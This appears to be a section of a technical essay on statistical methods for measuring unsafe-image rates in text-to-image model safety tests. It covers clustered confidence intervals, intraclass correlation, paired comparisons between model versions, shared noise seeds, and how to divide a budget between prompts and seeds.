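Franco, Little and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative Study of Confidence Intervals for Proportions in Complex Sample Surveys*, tested the Clopper–Pearson interval and seven others on simulated surveys. They generated clusters from the beta-binomial model, with true proportions of 5%, 10% and 30%, and drew 10,000 samples for each of 648 combinations of settings. When they used the true effective sample size, every method except the symmetric interval had good or overly cautious coverage. When they estimated the effective sample size from clustered data, coverage could be too low for every method, so the main problem was the estimate of the design effect rather than the choice of formula.

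Franco and colleagues got better coverage by assuming a single ICC for all strata and estimating it from the whole sample, which widened the intervals by about 7% on average. With the largest clusters and the highest ICC, every method still had coverage below the nominal level, although the shortfall for Clopper–Pearson was no more than 1.5 percentage points. Franco and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior for general use, and Clopper–Pearson only when caution matters most, as it arguably does in a safety test.

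Clustering is much milder in these simulations than in an image test. The clusters had at most seven members and the ICC was at most 0.25, so the design effect never exceeded 2.5. An image test with 50 seeds per prompt and an ICC of 0.5 has a design effect of 25.5. Franco and colleagues also excluded every sample with an estimated variance of zero, so their results do not cover a test with no unsafe images.

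### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian model can average over many values of the ICC instead of fixing one. The clustered model of Bowyer and colleagues uses a uniform prior from 0 to 1 for the unsafe rate and an exponential prior with mean 1 for $\alpha+\beta$, which puts the median ICC at 0.59. These priors give an upper bound of about 1.6% for the 100-by-50 test with no unsafe images.

The median ICC also rises to about 0.76, although the table contains no evidence of clustering. It rises because the prior allows high unsafe rates, and at such rates a table with no unsafe images is more likely if clustering is strong.

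Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates in their simulations from the same flat prior, so only about one in a hundred was below 1%. The method's good average coverage is therefore weak evidence about very safe models. (They also tried true rates that did not match the prior, and coverage generally stayed no worse than that of the symmetric interval.)

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against relying on supposedly neutral priors when an event has not yet occurred, because different ones can lead to conflicting advice. For 100 independent prompts that produced no unsafe images, a uniform prior gives an upper bound of 2.9%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.9%. The paper favors a prior that reflects what is known. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. For example, adding the upper bounds for nine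 harm categories would greatly exaggerate the total risk.

Engineers who certify safety-critical software often have no trustworthy prior. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) ask the assessor for only a few statements, such as their confidence that the failure rate meets a target. Salako and Zhao search all priors consistent with those statements for the one that gives the least confidence in the software. In their model, the outcome of each run can depend on whether the previous run failed.

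They found that a test without failures can sometimes support less confidence than a test with a few. The companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), helps to explain this. An unreliable system can pass a long test if its failures come in long streaks. A few isolated failures would rule out that possibility, but a clean record does not. Their model describes a sequence of runs, not separate prompts, so its numbers do not apply to image tests, but a clean image test has the same weakness.

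### Three unsafe images from one prompt or from three

Suppose the 100-by-50 test gives three unsafe images. The unsafe rate is 0.06% whether they come from one prompt or three. The table gives the 95% upper bounds, calculated here with the methods above.

| Method | No unsafe image | Three from one prompt | One from each of three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images independent | 0.06% | 0.16% | 0.16% |
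| Korn–Graubard, design effect estimated | undefined | 0.29% | 0.16% |
| Beta-binomial, ICC fixed at 0.5 | 0.67% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson, ICC fixed at 0.5 | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Bayesian, priors of Bowyer and colleagues | 1.6% | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Any prompt with an unsafe image counts as always unsafe | 3.0% | 4.7% | 7.6% |

The Korn–Graubard and beta-binomial rows rank the two cases in opposite order. When all three unsafe images come from one prompt, the estimated design effect is 3, so the Korn–Graubard interval is calculated as if the test had found one unsafe image in about 1,670. When they come from three prompts, the estimated design effect is slightly below 1. Parker and colleagues' standard does not let the effective sample size exceed the actual one, so the interval is the same as for independent images. The beta-binomial bound, with the ICC fixed at 0.5, depends on how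 many prompts failed at least once, so three failing prompts give a higher upper bound than one.

The counts help to decide which row to believe. At an ICC of 0.5, a prompt that fails at all has a 22% chance of failing exactly once in 50 seeds. Three such prompts would all fail exactly once only about 1% of the time, so the scattered unsafe images are good evidence that 0.5 is too high. At an ICC of 0.05, the same pattern would occur about 18% of the time, and the beta-binomial bound would be 0.3%. This evidence hardly changes the Bayesian model's result, because the model's prior gives an ICC below 0.1 a probability of only about 1 in 8,000. A tester who expects isolated failures should use a different prior.

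Three unsafe images from one prompt are compatible with strong clustering. At an ICC of 0.5, about 41% of prompts with any failures would have three or fewer. The estimated design effect of 3 corresponds to an ICC of 0.04, but that estimate rests on a single prompt that failed on 6% of its seeds, and the next risky prompt might fail on 90%. The bound of 0.29% is therefore too low, and a bound of 1.1% to 1.6% is easier to defend.

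Switching methods between tests can give a clean test a higher bound than a test with unsafe images. A tester who borrows an ICC of 0.5 when there are no unsafe images, but estimates the design effect otherwise, would report a bound of 0.67% for a clean test and 0.29% for a test with three unsafe images from one prompt. Testers can avoid this by keeping the borrowed value, or a prior centred on it, until several prompts have failed. Even with three unsafe images scattered across prompts, a tester can't rule out a separate, rare group of prompts that fail every time. If such a group made up 3% of all prompts, a test of 100 prompts would miss it about one time in twenty.

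## Comparing two models on the same prompts and seeds

Testers often want to know whether a change to a model, such as safety training, lowered its unsafe rate. If both versions run on the same prompts, testers can measure the change on each prompt, which usually gives a much narrower interval than comparing the two overall rates.

### One difference per prompt

Let $\bar{y}_{Ai}$ be the share of unsafe images from prompt $i$ before the training and $\bar{y}_{Bi}$ the share afterwards. Subtract one from the other and treat the $n$ differences as $n$ measurements:

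$$d_i = \bar{y}_{Bi}-\bar{y}_{Ai}, \qquad \hat{D} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i d_i, \qquad SE = \frac{s_d}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the differences. Bootstrapping the differences by prompt gives nearly the same standard error, as long as each resampled prompt includes its images from both models.

Suppose safety training changes the unsafe counts of the five prompts worked by hand earlier from 0, 0, 0, 1 and 4 out of 4 to 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3. The differences are 0, 0, 0, −25 and −25 percentage points. Their average is −10 points, with a standard error of 6.1. A tester who treats the two runs as unrelated has standard errors of 19.4 and 15.0 points, which combine to 24.5, four times as much. (Five prompts are still too few to show a fall. The t factor of 2.78 makes the paired margin 17 points.)

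Pairing helps because risky prompts tend to be risky for both models. Write the per-prompt rate before training as $\mu_A + a_i$, where $a_i$ is how far prompt $i$ lies above or below the average. Write the rate after training as $\mu_B + a_i + e_i$, where $e_i$ is whatever the training did to this prompt beyond the average change. Subtracting gives

$$p_{Bi}-p_{Ai} = (\mu_B-\mu_A) + e_i$$

The term $a_i$ cancels in the difference between the two models' rates, so a batch with too many risky prompts raises both rates without changing the difference. The cancellation is complete only if training changes every prompt's rate by the same number of percentage points. If training halves every rate, the two models' rates correlate perfectly, but the differences still have a quarter of the original between-prompt variance.

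Miller recommends paired differences for language models and gives a formula for readers who have only the two standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the models' scores:

$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

For an image test, the scores are the row shares. When the two standard errors are equal, a correlation of $r = 0.5$ halves the variance of the difference. (In Miller's worked example, the reduction is a third, which looks like an arithmetic error.) If a paper reported $r$ next to its two intervals, readers could make the comparison themselves.

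### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

Papers usually print one interval per model, and readers check whether the intervals overlap. This check is too strict even when the two estimates are independent. Two 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping when the rates are 3.92 standard errors apart, but a difference between independent estimates is already significant at the 5% level at 2.77 standard errors. When the models share prompts, the threshold is $1.96\sqrt{2(1-r)}$ standard errors, where $r$ is the correlation between the two estimates. This gives 1.96 for a correlation of 0.5 and 0.88 for 0.9.

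Non-overlapping intervals can also mislead if they are naive binomial intervals, which can be a third of the proper width with 16 seeds per prompt.

An unpaired significance test also discards the information in the shared prompts, which may have affected a result in *No Safe Dose*. Friedrich and colleagues trained one model on 7.94 million images and another on 1 million, with 1.2% unsafe images in both sets. On the same 10,000 prompts, the models produced 2,062 and 2,147 unsafe images, respectively. Friedrich and colleagues report no significant difference (p = 0.145) and conclude that filtering a fixed fraction works as well at the smaller scale. A standard unpaired test on the two counts gives the same p-value.

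A paired test would need the number of prompts whose label changed, which the paper does not report. If the ICC is 0.49 and the two models' per-prompt rates correlate at 0.9, the two labels for a prompt correlate at about 0.44, and the paired p-value would be about 0.05. The difference is less than one percentage point, so the practical conclusion probably still holds, but the lack of significance is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems.

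### The encoder-direction comparison

The 256-prompt test allows this kind of comparison because its two extra runs used the same prompts and seeds as the baseline. One run removed an "unsafe direction" from the encoded text, and the other removed a random direction. Friedrich and colleagues wanted to know whether the unsafe direction accounted for the model's remaining unsafe output. They calculated that direction as the difference between the average encodings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones.

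The unsafe rate was 15.58% at baseline, 16.82% without the unsafe direction and 15.43% without the random one. The paper gives an interval for each arm but none for the differences between them.

With an ICC of 0.49, the corrected standard error is about 1.6 points per arm. The table shows what this implies for the 1.24-point rise, assuming both arms have the same standard error. These figures are calculated from the published rates.

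| Correlation between the arms' row shares | Half-width of the difference (points) | Interval for the change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5 | −3.3 to 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | −2.0 to 4.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.2 to 2.7 |
| 0.97 | 0.8 | 0.5 to 2.0 |

The rise is significant only if the correlation between the arms is above about 0.93. A correlation that high is possible because the arms share their weights and seeds and differ only in the text encoding, but the published intervals don't show whether it is. They are also consistent with a small fall. Against the random-direction control, which is arguably the fairer baseline, the rise is 1.39 points and would be significant only if the correlation exceeded about 0.91.

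The number of unsafe images rises from 638 to 689 out of 4,096. Four prompts switching from always safe to always unsafe would more than account for this increase, so the result could easily change with another set of 256 prompts.

If the comparison is limited to these exact prompts, only seed noise contributes to the uncertainty. If that noise were independent between the arms, the interval's half-width would be about 1.1 points at an ICC of 0.49, slightly less than the observed rise. At an ICC of 0.28, the lowest value consistent with the published figures, the half-width would be about 1.35 points, slightly more than the observed rise.

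The evidence is much stronger for the paper's main conclusion, that this direction does not carry the remaining unsafe output. Even assuming no correlation, a fall of more than 3.3 points is implausible, so the direction accounts for at most about a fifth of the baseline rate.

### Why seeds matter more in a comparison

Pairing removes much of the prompt noise but leaves the seed noise of both models. Wang measured the remaining noise for more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that repeated sampling usually contributed more of it than the choice of questions.

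On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half the standard error from sampling. It was only about a sixth on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, for two models that had started from the same checkpoint. This pair is the closest case to a model before and after safety training. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised the difference between these two models from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

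This seems to contradict the earlier finding that the choice of prompts causes 94% of the variance of a single unsafe rate with 16 seeds. Both can be true, because a comparison cancels most of the prompt noise. Let $r_p$ be the correlation between the two models' true per-prompt rates. If the models have equal unsafe rates and equal ICCs, and their noise is independent, the variance of the difference is

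$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{D}) = \frac{2\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left[\rho(1-r_p) + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

With one image per prompt, an ICC of 0.49 and $r_p = 0.9$, the seed term (0.51) is about ten times the prompt term (0.049). The language-model results are consistent with this. Wang models the questions' success rates with a beta distribution whose parameters sum to 1, which corresponds to an ICC of exactly 0.5.

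Extra seeds therefore help more in a comparison than in a test of one model. The next table gives 95% half-widths in percentage points for 256 prompts with an unsafe rate of 15.58% and an ICC of 0.49.

| Seeds per prompt | Single rate | Difference, $r_p = 0.5$ | Difference, $r_p = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 4.7 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.5 |

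Going from 4 seeds to 16 narrows the interval for a single rate by 8%, but narrows the interval for a difference between similar models by 32%. (The last column gives 1.8 for 16 seeds instead of the 1.4 in the encoder table because seed noise weakens the correlation between row shares. A correlation of 0.9 between true rates becomes about 0.85.)

No one appears to have measured this split for image safety. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, and even there the split depends on the setting. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, sampling noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and question noise dominated at 0.2. Safety training might also drastically change a model's behavior on some prompts and leave it unchanged on others, which would lower $r_p$ and make prompts matter more again.

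### Starting both models from the same noise

The tester can also cancel some of the seed noise by starting both models from the same noise for each prompt and seed. Simulation researchers call this technique common random numbers, a literature that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) traces back to at least 1992. If $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the two within-prompt variances and $c$ is the average covariance between the two models' labels for the same prompt and noise, the seed part of the variance becomes

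$$\frac{w_A + w_B - 2c}{nm}$$

Using the same seeds for both models does not change the distribution of images each one produces, so the expected difference stays the same. If the models are identical and generation is repeatable, every pair of images matches and the difference contains no seed noise.

Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, proved the corresponding result for text. Their method gives two models the same random numbers to choose each word or word fragment. On three benchmarks, it reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. They expect it to help most when the models are similar, such as two fine-tuned versions of one model. Wang calls fixing the seed brittle because it fully removes sampling noise only for the exact same model. However, removing only some of the noise still helps when comparing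 two models.

Suppose, for illustration, that two image models' labels for the same prompt and noise have a within-prompt correlation of 0.5. With 256 prompts and $r_p = 0.9$, sharing the noise would narrow the interval from 4.7 points to 3.5 with one seed per prompt, but only from 1.8 to 1.6 with 16 seeds. Sharing therefore helps most when there are few seeds per prompt. It also cancels any seed effect common to all prompts, to the extent that both models have it.

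*Images Talk Back* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of the protocol. It studies a way to make image models follow prompts more closely by weakening the half-finished image's influence on the model's internal representation of the text, while keeping the model's weights frozen. The study used 553 prompts from GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects and attributes, with six seeds per prompt. For each prompt and seed, all methods started from the same initial noise. Adding the new method to standard guidance raised the score of the image model FLUX from 0.6661 to 0.7479.

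Yang and colleagues also report a standard deviation of 0.0033 across seeds for GenEval. Like other error bars based only on seeds, it does not include variation from the choice of prompts. It also does not show the benefit of matching the prompts and seeds. The spread of the 553 paired differences would reflect both. The formula $s_d/\sqrt{n}$ needs no adjustment for shared noise, because each difference already reflects its effect.

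### When the match breaks

Separately trained models can produce similar images from the same starting noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models trained on the same collection of small photographs, using identical starting noise and samplers that add no further noise. The models differed in architecture and training method, but even for the least similar pair of models, about 70% of the image pairs passed a copy detector's similarity threshold.

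Fine-tuning lowered this agreement when the training set was small but had little effect when it was large. Class-conditional models matched unconditional ones only where both produced the same type of content. This suggests that agreement will fail on exactly the prompts where safety training makes the model draw a different scene.

Some samplers also inject fresh noise at every step, so the tester has to give both models the same injected noise as well as the same starting noise. Emmerling, Günther and Kappel (2026), in *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization*, tested the effect of each on small models that generate faces, using a similarity scale on which 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. Average similarity was 0.91 between images from runs with the same injected noise and 0.02 between images from runs with different injected noise. With the same injected noise,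 changing the starting noise lowered the similarity only from 0.93 to 0.89. A tester who saves only the starting noise would therefore lose nearly all of the match between runs with such a sampler.

Two models given the same seed may still not get matching noise. If they work at different resolutions or compress images differently, they need noise arrays of different shapes, whose values don't correspond. If one takes more steps with a sampler that adds noise at each step, their random numbers stop matching. The comparison is still valid if the match is lost completely, but the covariance $c$ drops to about zero and the interval is as wide as with independent noise.

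A paired test compares two particular trained models, and no choice of prompts or seeds can show how much the results would change if the models were retrained. In one experiment, Friedrich and colleagues found that retraining with a second seed gave final rates within 0.4 points of the first. In another, the average rates of five models trained on the same fully filtered data ranged from 14.5% to 19.3%, though that table contains the apparent errors described earlier. A paper that recommends a training method must account for this variation, though a developer who will release one particular model can ignore it.

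### Prompts that became worse

The average unsafe rate can fall even when the model becomes less safe on some prompts. Suppose safety training lowers the unsafe rate by 20 points on 60 of the 256 prompts, raises it by 20 points on 20 others and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change is −3.1 points, with a confidence interval half-width of about 1.7 points for 16 seeds and independent noise. This fall is significant, but the interval doesn't show that 20 prompts got worse.

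In Xue and colleagues' test, the SAeUron defence reduced the number of unsafe images but increased the number of prompts that produced at least one. If no prompt's rate of unsafe images had risen, the share of prompts producing at least one could have increased only by chance. On 4,703 prompts, the increases are 3.3 and 7.8 standard errors even without pairing results by prompt, so the defence must have made some prompts riskier.

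The spread of the differences measures how much the effect varies, once the tester removes the seed noise from it:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(p_B-p_A) = s_d^2 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{m}$$

Here $s_i^2$ is the variance, across the seeds of prompt $i$, of the difference between the two models' labels. The correction is essential when there are few seeds. In Wang's check with five samples per question, omitting it gave a relative error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions. In the example above, the true standard deviation of the changes is 10.7 points, more than three times the average fall, so the tester would have reason to look further.

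Small changes in individual harm categories are weak evidence of a difference between two models. When Friedrich and colleagues cut the unsafe share of the training data from 1.21% to zero, the overall unsafe rate fell by 4 points, but images flagged for hate rose from 45 to 57 out of 10,000, for self-harm from 18 to 23, and for disasters from 131 to 140. Each of these increases is small enough to be due to chance.

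With matched noise and a repeatable sampler, the tester can also count the individual images that changed. Yang and colleagues did this with 500 pairs of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, each containing one success and one failure on the same prompt. Their intervention repaired 72.0% of the failures but spoiled 16.7% of the successes, rising to 26.4% on prompts with two objects. Half of all the images were failures by design, which made the intervention look very favourable. If the overall percentages held in a test where fewer than about 19% of images failed at the start, the intervention would spoil more images than it repaired.

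Without matched noise, such counts are meaningless, because a fresh seed turns many unsafe images safe even if the model has not changed.

A change on a single prompt is harder to judge than the average change across prompts. If a prompt's true rate is 30% for both models and the noise is independent, the second model will still produce at least four more unsafe images out of 16 than the first about 9% of the time. A list of the prompts with the largest increases will therefore include many whose true rate did not change. As with prompts chosen because they failed, only images from new seeds are fair evidence of whether these prompts changed.

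## Choosing how many prompts and how many seeds

Checking a suspicious prompt on new seeds leaves fewer images for new prompts. This tradeoff applies to every test with repeated seeds, and before the test begins, testers can use the variance formula to calculate how much precision they would lose by adding seeds instead of prompts.

### Dividing a fixed number of images

The table applies the formula to the running example, with an unsafe rate of 15.58% and an ICC of 0.49. In the second and third columns, the tester can generate at most 4,096 images and chooses how many prompts to spread them over. In the last two columns, the tester has only 256 prompts and can add only seeds. The half-widths are for 95% intervals for the unsafe rate over the wider set of prompts.

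| Seeds per prompt | Prompts, if 4,096 images | Half-width (points) | Images, if 256 prompts | Half-width (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | 1.1 | 256 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 1,024 | 1.7 | 1,024 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 512 | 2.3 | 2,048 | 3.3 |
| 16 | 256 | 3.2 | 4,096 | 3.2 |
| Unlimited | | | unlimited | 3.1 |

For a fixed total of $T$ images with $m$ seeds per prompt, the variance of the rate is the within-prompt variance plus $m$ times the between-prompt variance, all divided by $T$, so it can only grow with $m$. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same result for text and concludes that one response per prompt is best, provided that more independent prompts are available and cost nothing.

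When the number of prompts is capped, the first few seeds do most of the work. Medical researchers meet the same limit when they randomise whole clinics. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* points out that only so many clinics agree to take part, and that recruiting more patients in each adds limited precision. So a tester with few prompts should first check that the planned margin is possible at all. Even with unlimited seeds, a half-width of $h$ requires

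$$n \ge \frac{1.96^2\,\rho\,\mu(1-\mu)}{h^2}$$

For a half-width of 2 points in the running example, that is about 620 prompts.

Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, measured the tradeoff between more questions and more repeated answers. They compared two search strategies for a language model that looks up documents before it answers, using about 34 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) for each of several designs. The standard error was 1.03 points with 446 questions and one answer per search run, and 1.54 with 174 questions and five answers per run. But the design with more questions needed 5,435 search requests instead of 2,128, and once they counted fees in dollars, they could no longer tell which of the two designs was more efficient.

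### When a prompt costs more than an image

Let a new prompt cost $c_p$ to find, write and check, and let each image cost $c_i$ to generate and judge. The test costs $n(c_p + m c_i)$, so for a fixed budget the variance is proportional to

$$\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right)(c_p + m c_i)$$

After multiplying out, only two terms depend on $m$: $\rho\,m\,c_i$, which grows with it, and $(1-\rho)\,c_p/m$, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives the cost-optimal number of seeds:

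$$m_{\text{opt}} = \sqrt{\frac{c_p}{c_i}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Survey planners weigh the same two quantities. Aliaga and Ren (2006) explain that the best number of interviews per district depends on the cost ratio and the ICC. They also explain that interviewers must list a district's households before picking any, which is a major expense.

If a prompt costs as much as 100 images and the ICC is 0.49, the formula gives $\sqrt{100 \times 0.51/0.49} = 10.2$, or about 10 seeds per prompt. The next table adds other costs and the lowest and highest ICCs that the published figures allow.

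| Cost of a prompt, in images | ICC 0.28 | ICC 0.49 | ICC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 51 | 32 | 16 |

The exact number of seeds per prompt matters little. If adding a prompt costs as much as generating 100 images and the ICC is 0.49, anything from 5 to 20 seeds keeps the variance within 5% of its minimum for a fixed budget, while a single seed raises it by 70%. At the optimum, the share of the budget spent on images equals the share of the variance that comes from seeds (both are about 9% here), so comparing the two shares is an easy way to check an existing design.

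Sixteen seeds per prompt would be optimal if adding a prompt took the same resources as generating about 246 images. Friedrich and colleagues already had 10,000 prompts, so using more of them took no additional resources, and they had no reason to repeat seeds if they only wanted to estimate the overall rate.

The best number of seeds per prompt can vary widely with real prices. Assume that a GPU costs $2 an hour and that having a person write and check a prompt costs $1. Friedrich and colleagues used about 142 GPU-hours to generate roughly a million images and 44 more to run four judges on them, or about $0.0004 per image. Dai and colleagues used a slower model that took about 48 seconds per image, or $0.027, and paid a commercial judge about $0.001 per image. One prompt therefore costs as much as 2,700 images in the first study and 36 in the second. At an ICC of 0.49, the best number of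 seeds per prompt is 53 for the first study and 6 for the second.

*DepthBenchCAD* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence from computer-aided design (CAD) that costs matter this much. It tested language models that write programs for editable 3D objects, and checked each program under up to 16 changes of its dimensions. On a fixed budget, going from 4 to 16 checks per program raised the squared error of the estimated failure rate by 69% for a system whose programs cost no more than a check, but lowered it by 58% for a system whose programs cost 16 times as much.

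### Miller's rule for when to stop

Miller gives a rule that doesn't take cost into account. More answers per question hardly help once the within-question variance divided by the number of answers is much smaller than the between-question variance. In the example where the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the within-question variance is twice the between-question variance, so reaching that point takes well over 2 answers per question. Compared with one answer per question, two cut the variance of the average by a third, four by a half and six by five-ninths, and the reduction can never exceed two-thirds.

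In the running example, the two parts of the variance are nearly equal, so the benefit of extra seeds levels off sooner. Compared with one seed per prompt, two seeds cut the variance by about 26%, four by 38%, and unlimited seeds by 51%.

The rule identifies the point beyond which more answers per question are wasted, but even before that point, using those answers on new questions may reduce the variance more. Six answers to each of Miller's questions cut the variance by five-ninths, whereas six times as many questions with one answer each would cut it by five-sixths.

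*AtelierEval* (2026), a test of how well people and language models write image prompts, generates four images per prompt and reports that four are enough for stable results. That is plausible for an average over a fixed set of prompts, but it doesn't show that the test's 360 tasks are enough. The test also keeps only the highest-scoring of the four images, so its scores would tend to rise with more seeds.

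### Reasons to run several seeds anyway

Even if prompts are free, a tester needs a second seed on some of them to estimate the ICC. Under the beta-binomial model, 2,048 prompts with two seeds each would estimate the ICC with a standard error of about 0.03, slightly lower than the 0.04 from 256 prompts with 16 seeds each. The 2,048-prompt design would also narrow the margin for the unsafe rate from 3.2 points to 1.4.

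Sorting individual prompts into risky and safe takes more seeds than that. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 20 stored answers per question and found that decisions about single questions agreed better with the full set when they used 15 answers than when they used 5. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the 15 are among the 20. How the tester combines the seeds also matters. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) flagged prompts with low success rates and found that pooling all 128 responses gave a more reproducible list than requiring four separate blocks of 32 to agree.

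Checking that one particular prompt is safe takes the most seeds. If a prompt fails 5% of the time, 16 seeds have a 56% chance of producing at least one failure, and 59 seeds have a 95% chance. When the aim is to collect failing prompts, more prompts with fewer seeds each work better. The 256 prompts with 16 seeds each turned up 109 that failed at least once. One seed for each of 4,096 similar prompts would produce the same number of images and would be expected to turn up about 640 failing prompts.

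Extra seeds also help more in a paired comparison, where most of the prompt noise cancels. But if new prompts are free, using one seed on more prompts still gives a narrower interval for a given number of images. The variance formula shows that this always holds for a difference between two average rates. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) seems to contradict this, because its simulations of model comparisons found that, for a fixed total of ratings, as many as 100 per item could make results more reproducible. However, some of the metrics it examined may depend on the spread of answers within an item, which can't be measured from a single rating.

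When the target is exactly the tested prompts, only the seeds add uncertainty, so running more seeds is the direct way to reduce it. A half-width of half a point for the 256 prompts would take 41 seeds each. If the fixed list is too long to run in full, the prompts left out add uncertainty too. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) gives the variance for that case, where more items reduce one part and more repeats reduce another. Messing's plan for a limited pool of MMLU questions used all 170 questions left after a pilot of 30 before adding more wordings of the instructions. An alternative plan that could only add questions stopped improving once it had used them all.

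With a fixed list, the tester can also give some prompts more seeds than others. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, recommends Neyman allocation, which makes each prompt's number of seeds proportional to the standard deviation of its results. When each result is a zero or a one, prompts with rates near 50% get the most seeds. If the tester knew every rate in advance, this allocation would roughly halve the fixed-prompt variance in the running example.

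Since the rates are unknown, the paper estimates the standard deviations from a small first round, which can bias the overall rate in an image test. If a prompt's first four images are all safe, its estimated standard deviation is zero and it gets no more seeds, so the test misses any rare failures. Prompts that failed early by bad luck do get more seeds, and their estimated rates come back down. Under the fitted beta curve, four first-round seeds and a long second round would give an overall rate of about 14.2% instead of 15.6%. The tester can avoid this bias by giving every prompt at least one seed in the second round and calculating the rate from that round alone.

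### A pilot to estimate the intraclass correlation

Suppose a tester runs a pilot of 50 prompts with four seeds each and gets an ICC of 0.49. Under the beta-binomial model, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.11, so values from 0.27 to 0.71 are plausible. The table gives, to the nearest ten, the number of prompts the main test would then need for a half-width of 2 points.

| Seeds per prompt in the main test | ICC 0.27 | ICC 0.49 | ICC 0.71 |
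|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,260 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| 4 | 570 | 780 | 990 |
| 16 | 400 | 660 | 920 |

A plan with 16 seeds per prompt depends heavily on the ICC, while a plan with one seed per prompt does not depend on it. The pilot's estimate of the unsafe rate is also rough, with a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. If the true rate were 20%, every number in the table would rise by about a fifth.

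Trial designers handle an uncertain ICC by planning for the worst plausible case. *Maximin Efficiencies under Treatment-Dependent Costs and Outcome Variances* finds each design's lowest efficiency over the plausible ICCs, then chooses the design whose lowest value is highest. *Efficient design of partially nested randomized trials* puts the largest plausible ICC and variances into its formulas. For an image test, the worst case is also the largest ICC. If the ICC is 0.71 and a prompt costs as much as 100 images, the optimum falls from 10 seeds to 6. If the ICC turns out to be 0.49, using 6 seeds instead of 10 raises the variance by only about 2%.

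A small pilot with two seeds per prompt can misestimate how much of the variance comes from prompts. In Ning and colleagues' data, questions seemed to cause 70% of the variance with two search runs per question, but 32% with five runs on the same 48 questions. A tester doesn't need this estimate if the pilot and the main test use the same number of seeds per prompt. The standard deviation of the pilot's row shares, divided by the square root of the main test's number of prompts, then predicts the main test's standard error. Ning and colleagues' forecasts by this method came within 3.5% of the measured values, about as close as those from the full variance model.

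Elaborate pilots may not be worth running. In the CAD study, the full pilot correctly predicted whether more checks per program would help in nine of ten comparisons, but it required two to nearly six times the resources of the main test. On average, using all 16 checks did slightly better than the designs based on the pilot. A pilot of that size makes sense only if many later tests can reuse its estimates.

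### Detecting a fall from 15% to 12%

Suppose a developer expects safety training to lower the unsafe rate from 15% to 12% and wants a test that is likely to detect it. The calculation assumes that:

- both models run on the same prompts, which are a random sample from the wider set;
- the ICC is 0.49 for both models;
- the two models' true per-prompt rates have a correlation of 0.9;
- every image has its own independent noise, and the same judge labels all images;
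- the test is two-sided at the 5% level and should detect a true fall of 3 points 80% of the time.

Miller's sample-size formula, in the notation used here, is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left[\omega^2 + \frac{w_A+w_B}{m}\right]$$

The 0.84 comes from the 80% requirement, $\delta$ is the fall to detect, $\omega^2$ is the variance across prompts of the true change, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the within-prompt variances. At rates of 15% and 12%, the between-prompt variances are 0.0625 and 0.0517, which with a correlation of 0.9 gives $\omega^2 = 0.0119$. The within-prompt variances add up to 0.1189. With four seeds per prompt for each model,

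$$n = \frac{7.85}{0.0009}\,(0.0119 + 0.0297) \approx 363$$

(Miller's own example arrives at 969 questions for a 3-point difference. It carries over the arithmetic slip in the paired variance mentioned earlier, and the corrected figure is 727.)

| Seeds per prompt, each model | Different prompts for each model | Same prompts, correlation 0.5 | Same prompts, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,033 per model | 1,538 | 1,141 |
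| 4 | 1,256 per model | 760 | 363 |
| 16 | 1,061 per model | 566 | 169 |

In the last column, using four seeds instead of one cuts the number of prompts by two-thirds and raises the number of images by only a quarter, from 2,282 to 2,904. If a prompt costs as much as 100 images, the cheapest design has about 22 seeds per model on 151 prompts, which is twice the optimal number of seeds for a single rate.

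A developer who treated all images as independent would plan 2,033 images per model, which is 127 prompts at 16 seeds each. A correctly calculated test of that size would detect the fall only 16% of the time with different prompts for each model, and 68% of the time with shared prompts and a correlation of 0.9.

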